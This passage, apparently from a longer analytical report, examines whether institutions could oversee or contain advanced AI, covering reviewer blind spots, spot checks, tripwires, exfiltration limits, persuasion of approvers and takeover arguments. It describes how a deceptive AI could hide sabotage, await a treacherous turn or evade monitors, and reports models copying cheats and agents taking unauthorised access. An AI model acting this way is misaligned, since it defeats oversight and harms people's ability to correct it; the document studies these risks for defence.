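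*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that legal rights would also protect AI systems from one another, so none would need to seek dominance to be safe. But the paper would give each system inalienable ownership of its weights and the compute it needs to exist, which could make a dangerous system very hard to switch off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds that shutdown could remain lawful if it followed due process. Emergency orders like those in banking would fit that approach, with the hearing held after the shutdown, because a system that got its hearing first might use the delay to escape.

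### When overseers share a flaw

Extra reviewers help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 10% of sabotaged code. The table shows how often they all miss it under three assumptions. In the middle column, all the reviewers miss the same 5% of the sabotage, and their other errors are independent.

| Number of reviewers | Independent errors | Shared blind spot of 5% | Identical errors |
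|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 10% |

With five reviewers, the shared blind spot makes failure 5,000 times as likely as it would be if their errors were independent. Adding a hundred more reviewers would hardly reduce the chance of failure. A saboteur that found the blind spot could also put all its sabotage there, and the reviewers would then catch none of it.

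Using reviewers from different developers should reduce the overlap in their errors. After seeing an accepted cheat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials, while every OpenAI model became more likely to cheat. But Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. No developer's models seem reliably honest, which is a good reason to mix them. Their errors may still overlap, since developers train on much of the same text with similar methods. A company could measure this by planting known faults and counting how often two reviewers miss the same ones. If each misses 10% of the faults and their errors are independent, both should miss about 1%.

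Different reviewers could still share an interest in staying silent, and rewards for reporting address that problem. American antitrust authorities use a similar method against cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. Suppose ten AI systems could join a plot, and each thinks every other system has a 10% chance of reporting it. A system that stays silent expects only a 39% chance that none of the other nine will report the plot, so a reward worth more than 39% of its share of the winnings makes reporting the better choice. If the ten are copies that all decide alike, none has reason to doubt the others, and the reward would have to exceed the whole share. If the winnings were control of the world, there might be no reward large enough. Rewards should also go only to confirmed reports of faults that the reporter did not cause, or reviewers could profit by planting faults.

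Human spot checks help because people probably make different mistakes from AI reviewers. Even research on AI misbehaviour now depends partly on AI reviewers. Vaid used language models to confirm which agents had cheated, and Srinivasan and colleagues used one to judge whether agents had avoided responsibility. Suppose people check a random 1% of the work that AI reviewers approve and always recognise sabotage. If a model sabotages 100 pieces of work, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise sabotage only half the time, the chance falls to 39%. But if the model waits and sabotages a single crucial piece, the chance is at most 1%. People should therefore always check the few decisions that would be hardest to reverse, such as whether to trust a new model to oversee its successor, and check the rest at random.

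## Whether human institutions can hold a superintelligence in check

Most of the checks described so far work only if the overseer can roughly keep up with the AI system it oversees. Sceptics argue that a superintelligence would leave every human overseer behind, so no institution designed by humans could check one once it existed. On their account a check has four steps, and a superintelligence would defeat all of them:

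1. People have to see what the system is doing, but it could hide its actions and its aims.
2. They have to understand what they see, but its plans could be too complex for anyone to judge.
3. They have to decide in time, but it could think thousands of times faster than a committee.
4. They have to enforce the decision, but by then it could be too powerful to stop.

A check fails if any one step fails. An institution with an independent 80% chance of completing each step would complete all four only 41% of the time. Answering the sceptics therefore requires an institution that does well at every step, or a check that skips some.

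### Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, lists six abilities Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI system trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. An ability counts only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. The system would not need all six at the start, because one that was very good at AI research could give itself the others.

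Even an untrustworthy superintelligence would have good reason to behave well while people could still switch it off. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Institutions mostly decide whom to trust by looking at past conduct, but a long record of good behaviour would look the same whether the system was trustworthy or was waiting until people could no longer stop it.

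Bostrom also considered ways to limit what a system can do. People could isolate it, give it incentives to cooperate, restrict its abilities or information, or set tripwires that shut it down when it crosses a set limit. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, notes that an isolated system still has to interact with somebody to be useful, and that a strong one could infer a great deal from very little information. Bostrom thought people would have to impose any such limit before the system became superintelligent, as the legal philosopher John Danaher explained for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology.

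Timing is also central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect an AI system trained to succeed at difficult tasks to act as though it wanted to succeed, as Lawfare's review explains, and therefore to treat any attempt to switch it off as an obstacle. Adler's review quotes their description of a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to resist, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", but they have to work after it on the first try, with no chance to start again as engineers can when they lose a Mars probe.

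The same difficulty applies to institutions, since nobody can rehearse an emergency shutdown against a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Adler considers the objection that people might catch a misaligned system early and turn it off. The method for catching it would then have to work the first time, though Adler is torn about whether this fully answers the objection.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, though they do not claim to know how. Similarly, anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat a human player without being able to predict its moves. *The Problem*, published by their organisation, MIRI, describes a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as people, doing about two hundred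 years of thinking every week. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

The chess comparison leaves out starting advantages, though. Skill cannot make up for every disadvantage, so a grandmaster who starts a slow game with an extra queen should beat any program. Human institutions would start with nearly all the resources, including the power stations, chip factories and armies. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might compare with a person as an elephant does with a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

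MIRI answers that the real world allows many more kinds of attack than a chessboard does. People also give up some of their advantage each time they connect AI to another bank or weapon. So the argument depends a great deal on how far ahead the system is and how much of their advantage people have already given up, which the term "superintelligence" doesn't specify.

### Checking an answer nobody could have found

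People can often check work they could not have done. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Cole said that finding those two numbers had taken him "three years of Sundays", but a patient person can confirm the answer with pencil and paper.

Proof-checking languages such as Lean extend this to whole theorems. The author writes out every step in a formal language, and a small program tests whether each step follows from fixed rules. When Thomas Hales proved a four-hundred-year-old conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, referees spent years checking the proof and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then wrote a formal version, which a computer finished checking in 2014. A reader of such a proof doesn't have to trust its author, so the author could be a superintelligence. Nobody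 even has to read the proof, because the program could report only "valid" or "invalid" and delete the rest. That would leave the system little chance to slip in a message that manipulates the reader.

Someone still has to check that the theorem expresses what people meant. This is usually manageable in mathematics, because the statement is much shorter than the proof, but it is harder with software. A proof might show that a program never lets one user read another's files, but only under certain assumptions about the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed that common processors leak secrets through tiny differences in timing, and a proof about the program's logic alone would not have ruled that out.

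Strategic advice is much harder to check. Suppose a superintelligence recommends a reform of the banking system. Nobody has a formula for a good outcome or a complete list of the rules of an economy, and the results may take ten years to appear. Experts can look for mistakes, but a deceptive system would put the harm where they were least likely to look. Asking another AI to criticise the plan might help, though the oversight experiments described earlier give little reason to rely on that.

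Intentions are even harder to verify, because a system with bad intentions can behave well. Suppose an overseer thinks a system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that a misaligned one would misbehave in 1% of tests. If the system passes 500 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1%. But if a misaligned system would always recognise a test and behave well, the chance stays at 50% however many tests the system passes.

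Looking inside the system could break this deadlock, but MIRI warns that if developers reject models for having suspicious thoughts, training may hide those thoughts. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less AI research, they could lose the expertise needed to spot problems.

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and a co-author, concludes that the control problem has no solution. Yampolskiy thinks control would require people to explain and predict a superintelligence's choices and to verify both the explanations and the predictions, which he thinks they cannot do. This requirement is stricter than necessary. A chess website rejects an illegal move by the strongest program in the world without any information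 about why the program chose it. The world as a whole has no such rulebook, but parts of it do. A bank can refuse every payment above a limit, and a laboratory can refuse to make any DNA sequence on a list, whoever is asking.

### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Some limits hold however clever the opponent is. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a report for the research organisation RAND that looks for safeguards based on such limits. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a message that an AI system called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan grows more capable, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals and adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as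 the message and is used only once. If AIvan intercepts an encrypted five-letter word, every five-letter word is still as likely as it was before. More intelligence would not help, because the intercepted text contains no information about the message except its length.

Similar reasoning applies to a system trying to escape. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and its data centre limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte a second, the model would need more than eleven days to copy itself out. A guard could notice the traffic without understanding it. But the guard would probably miss a short program or a persuasive email to an engineer that let the system escape another way.

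Vermeer and Heitzenrater think persuasion is less certain to work than people assume, and more likely to expose the system. They suggest requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. How well this works depends on what happens when somebody refuses. The table is based on the assumption that the system has the same chance of persuading each person, regardless of whether it persuades the others.

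| Chance of persuading one person | One person can approve | Any three of five can approve | Three must approve, and any refusal stops the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 73% |

Against a very persuasive system, requiring approval from any three of five people is less safe than relying on one person, because the system can fail to persuade two of them and still succeed. Stopping the system at the first refusal is better in every row, but the safeguard still has a 73% chance of failing in the worst case. In that case, it would be wiser to keep the system from talking to the people whose approval it needs.

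Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as an untested hypothesis and do not promise perfect containment. They expect good safeguards to "deny, delay, and expose" what a hostile system does. The delay would be valuable if people used it, but a week is not much help to an institution that needs a year to act.

### Deciding before the event

A superintelligence thinking at 10,000 times human speed would have the equivalent of 27 years to think during a one-day meeting, and about four days in the 35 seconds in which OpenAI says its staff can cut off a research model. Much smaller differences matter too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration in technology with a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, as saying that the United States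 would have taken a course "filled with far more risks" if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

People can avoid some of this by deciding in advance. An automatic stop, like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, takes effect without anyone having to meet first. But it responds only to conditions that somebody thought of beforehand and that a machine can measure, and a superintelligence that knew the conditions could stay just short of triggering them.

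A better design makes stopping the default. Many trains use air pressure to hold their brakes off, so a broken hose stops the train. Similarly, the chips running a powerful model could work only while several institutions kept renewing a permit, perhaps every hour. If the officials couldn't agree or couldn't understand what the model was doing, it would stop. This partly answers the sceptics' points about seeing, understanding and deciding, because the institutions would no longer have to prove that something was wrong before stopping the model.

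A simulation by Luuk gives some support to checkpoints of this sort. In a digital setting, a highly intelligent agent made all the discoveries available to it 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because approvals took the same time however intelligent the agent was. But the simulated agent could not forge or bypass an approval, and sceptics dispute whether the same would be true of a superintelligence.

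Permits would also become a formality if officials renewed them without review. As hospitals and power grids relied more on the model, an unnecessary stop would do more harm, so officials would feel growing pressure to renew.

### How weaker parties restrain stronger ones

An institution can restrain something cleverer or stronger than itself. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and citizens cannot outfight an army, but both groups often get their way. They rely on dependence, numbers and replaceability, and full automation would affect each of these differently.

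Refusing to cooperate can defeat a coup because its leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders, as happened in Moscow in 1991. In Germany in March 1920, a general strike ended a coup after about four days, and senior civil servants and the central bank also refused to help. If AI systems ran the trains and the bank, there would be no workers there to go on strike.

The AI would also depend on people for a time, because people mine the metals, build the chips and repair the power lines. The science writer Brian Clegg, whom *Superintelligence 13* quotes, thought that Bostrom had given too little attention to shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. This would work against a system in one known building, but not against one that had copied itself to thousands of computers around the world. Once robots could do the physical work, the AI would no longer need people.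 Some economists argue that even then it would gain by trading with them, since a weaker partner is always relatively better at something. MIRI objects that people did not keep trading with horses after they invented the car. Trade would protect people only while the AI gained more from trading with them than from taking what they have.

Citizens benefit from their numbers because an army cannot arrest everyone. Full automation would give the AI this advantage. By the estimate given earlier, one developer's computers could already supply the equivalent of millions of researchers, and copies of a model are much easier to coordinate than a crowd.

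Of the checks that human institutions use, the power to replace someone would probably survive best. Shareholders can dismiss a manager who knows more than they do because somebody else can do the job. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expects people to treat AI similarly and reprogram any system whose decisions they dislike. MIRI replies that a system with a goal would resist, because a new goal would keep it from achieving the old one. Both could be right at different times. People can replace a model easily while it is weak and they have something to replace it with. An institution could stay able to do so for longer by keeping an older model ready, training staff to work without AI, and practising the switch every year. These precautions cost money and bring no benefit in an ordinary year, so institutions facing competition would tend to drop them unless the law required them.

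### The case that people will stay in control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that institutions will face a superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they predict that AI will transform the world over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and customers have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and processes. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

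Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. However capable a system is, it can affect the world only through the access people give it, and people can limit that access in many ways. Companies can audit and monitor systems, restrict their permissions and design them to fail safely. Companies have good commercial reasons to do so, since an AI nobody can control is a bad product. As AI takes over other tasks, more and more human jobs would consist of supervising it.

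They also doubt that AI can leave people as far behind in politics as it has in chess. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because the unpredictability of the world limits success at these tasks more than the weakness of human brains does. They would therefore put more effort into making society resilient than into keeping AI out of the wrong hands, which tends to concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

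Much of this still looks right in December 2026, because courts, hospitals and ministries change slowly whatever the models can do. But it is weakest inside AI developers, where an intelligence explosion would begin. A developer can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without having to persuade customers and with almost no regulation to satisfy. At Anthropic, AI took over about a quarter of the research work within months. The Hugging Face hack also weakens the claim that AI has only the power people give it, because OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them.

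Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the hack was a security failure, and that OpenAI responded as a normal company would, by pausing some training and tightening its monitoring. That is a good answer as long as failures stay small enough to learn from, but Yudkowsky and Soares think one will eventually be too large.

### Losing control without a revolt

The sceptical argument assumes a system that turns against people, but Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions could stop serving people even if no AI system turned against them. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI supplied what people now supply, those institutions would have less reason to serve human interests.

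More than four-fifths of the US federal government's revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so the government has a strong interest in a population that is healthy, educated and at work. If most revenue came from a few AI companies instead, officials would have more reason to please those companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their citizens.

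Each change could also speed up the others. AI companies that earned more could spend more on lobbying, and friendlier laws would let them automate more work. AI systems that wrote most of the news could make all of this seem normal. Anyone who held back would lose out to those who didn't, so people might see where things were heading and still be unable to stop it.

None of the four steps of a check deals well with this process. People could see every change and understand it, and they would have years to decide, but no single event would justify enforcement. People would still have votes and could own shares in the AI companies. Those are real protections, and an aligned AI could help people use them. But votes and property rights last only as long as courts, police forces and armies uphold them, and those institutions would no longer depend on the public for staff or money.

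Norway is a hopeful exception among oil states. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. One country is weak evidence, but it suggests that institutions are more likely to survive new wealth if they are strong before it arrives.

### What the computability proof leaves open

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. If so, the debate over institutions would be largely irrelevant.

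The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were a perfect harm detector, a program that could determine whether running any given program would harm people. Take any harmless program P and input x, and write a new program that first runs P on x and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when P stops, so the detector would reveal whether P stops. Since Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, a perfect harm detector cannot exist.

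The reasoning is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the title. It shows only that no detector can give a correct yes or no for every possible program. A cautious detector can also answer "not sure", and its owner can refuse to run any program that gets that answer. Engineers already work like this. Turing's result also means that no tool can find every fault in every program, but aircraft makers can write flight software in a restricted style that their tools can check.

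Containment also doesn't always require predicting what a program will do. A computer with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever program it runs. The proof applies equally to a detector for ordinary spreadsheets, so it has nothing to do with intelligence. It does establish that nobody should expect a universal safety scanner for AI. A cautious scanner might refuse every system capable enough to be worth running, which is a serious practical problem, but the proof does not show that this would happen.

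### Three separate questions

People who ask whether institutions could check a superintelligence may have in mind constraining an aligned system, constraining a misaligned one, or preventing a dangerous one from being built. The sceptical argument differs in strength across these three cases.

An aligned superintelligence would help with its own oversight, and could explain its plans honestly and warn people about mistakes. The danger would come from whoever gave it orders. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence confers and how much easier it makes dangerous technologies to reach, rather than a system that goes rogue. *Superintelligence 13* describes a similar division in Bostrom's book between the problem of making an AI serve its developers and the older problem of making the developers serve whoever employs them, and solving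 the first would not solve the second.

Human institutions have centuries of experience with that older problem, and a law-following superintelligence could give them help they have never had. A court would not need to be stronger than the system's owner, because the system would refuse an unlawful order.

The sceptics are probably right that courts and inspectors could not stop a misaligned superintelligence that was far more capable than people and free to act. Safeguards might expose it or hold it back for a while if it were only somewhat more capable, ran on chips that stop by default and could affect the world through only a few narrow channels. But nobody knows how large a lead would defeat those safeguards, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect developers to accept such limits. On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, they answer the question of whether developers can just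 keep an AI in a box with "They won't." MIRI's reason is commercial, since companies build AI to change the world and give it the access it needs to do so.

Prevention means checking people instead of a superintelligence, so every step is easier. Officials can understand what a training run is even if they could not understand the system it would produce. Companies act at human speed, at least until AI runs them, and governments can already fine or close them. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for frontier development, combining monitoring like that in its draft treaty with a settled chain of command for ordering a shutdown. It points out that this would also help in smaller emergencies, such as AI systems getting stuck in a loop and flooding the internet with traffic.

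Carlsmith calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is strong even for people who have not decided whether to slow down. Carlsmith is more worried about using the brakes internationally, because many ways of doing so would concentrate power over AI, and some could leave authoritarian governments relatively stronger. It is also hard to know when to use them, because a misaligned system would have strong reason to look safe until it was too late. A government that waited for bad behaviour might not see any in time, so it would have to choose a stopping point based on a system's capabilities and keep to it even if the system had done nothing wrong.
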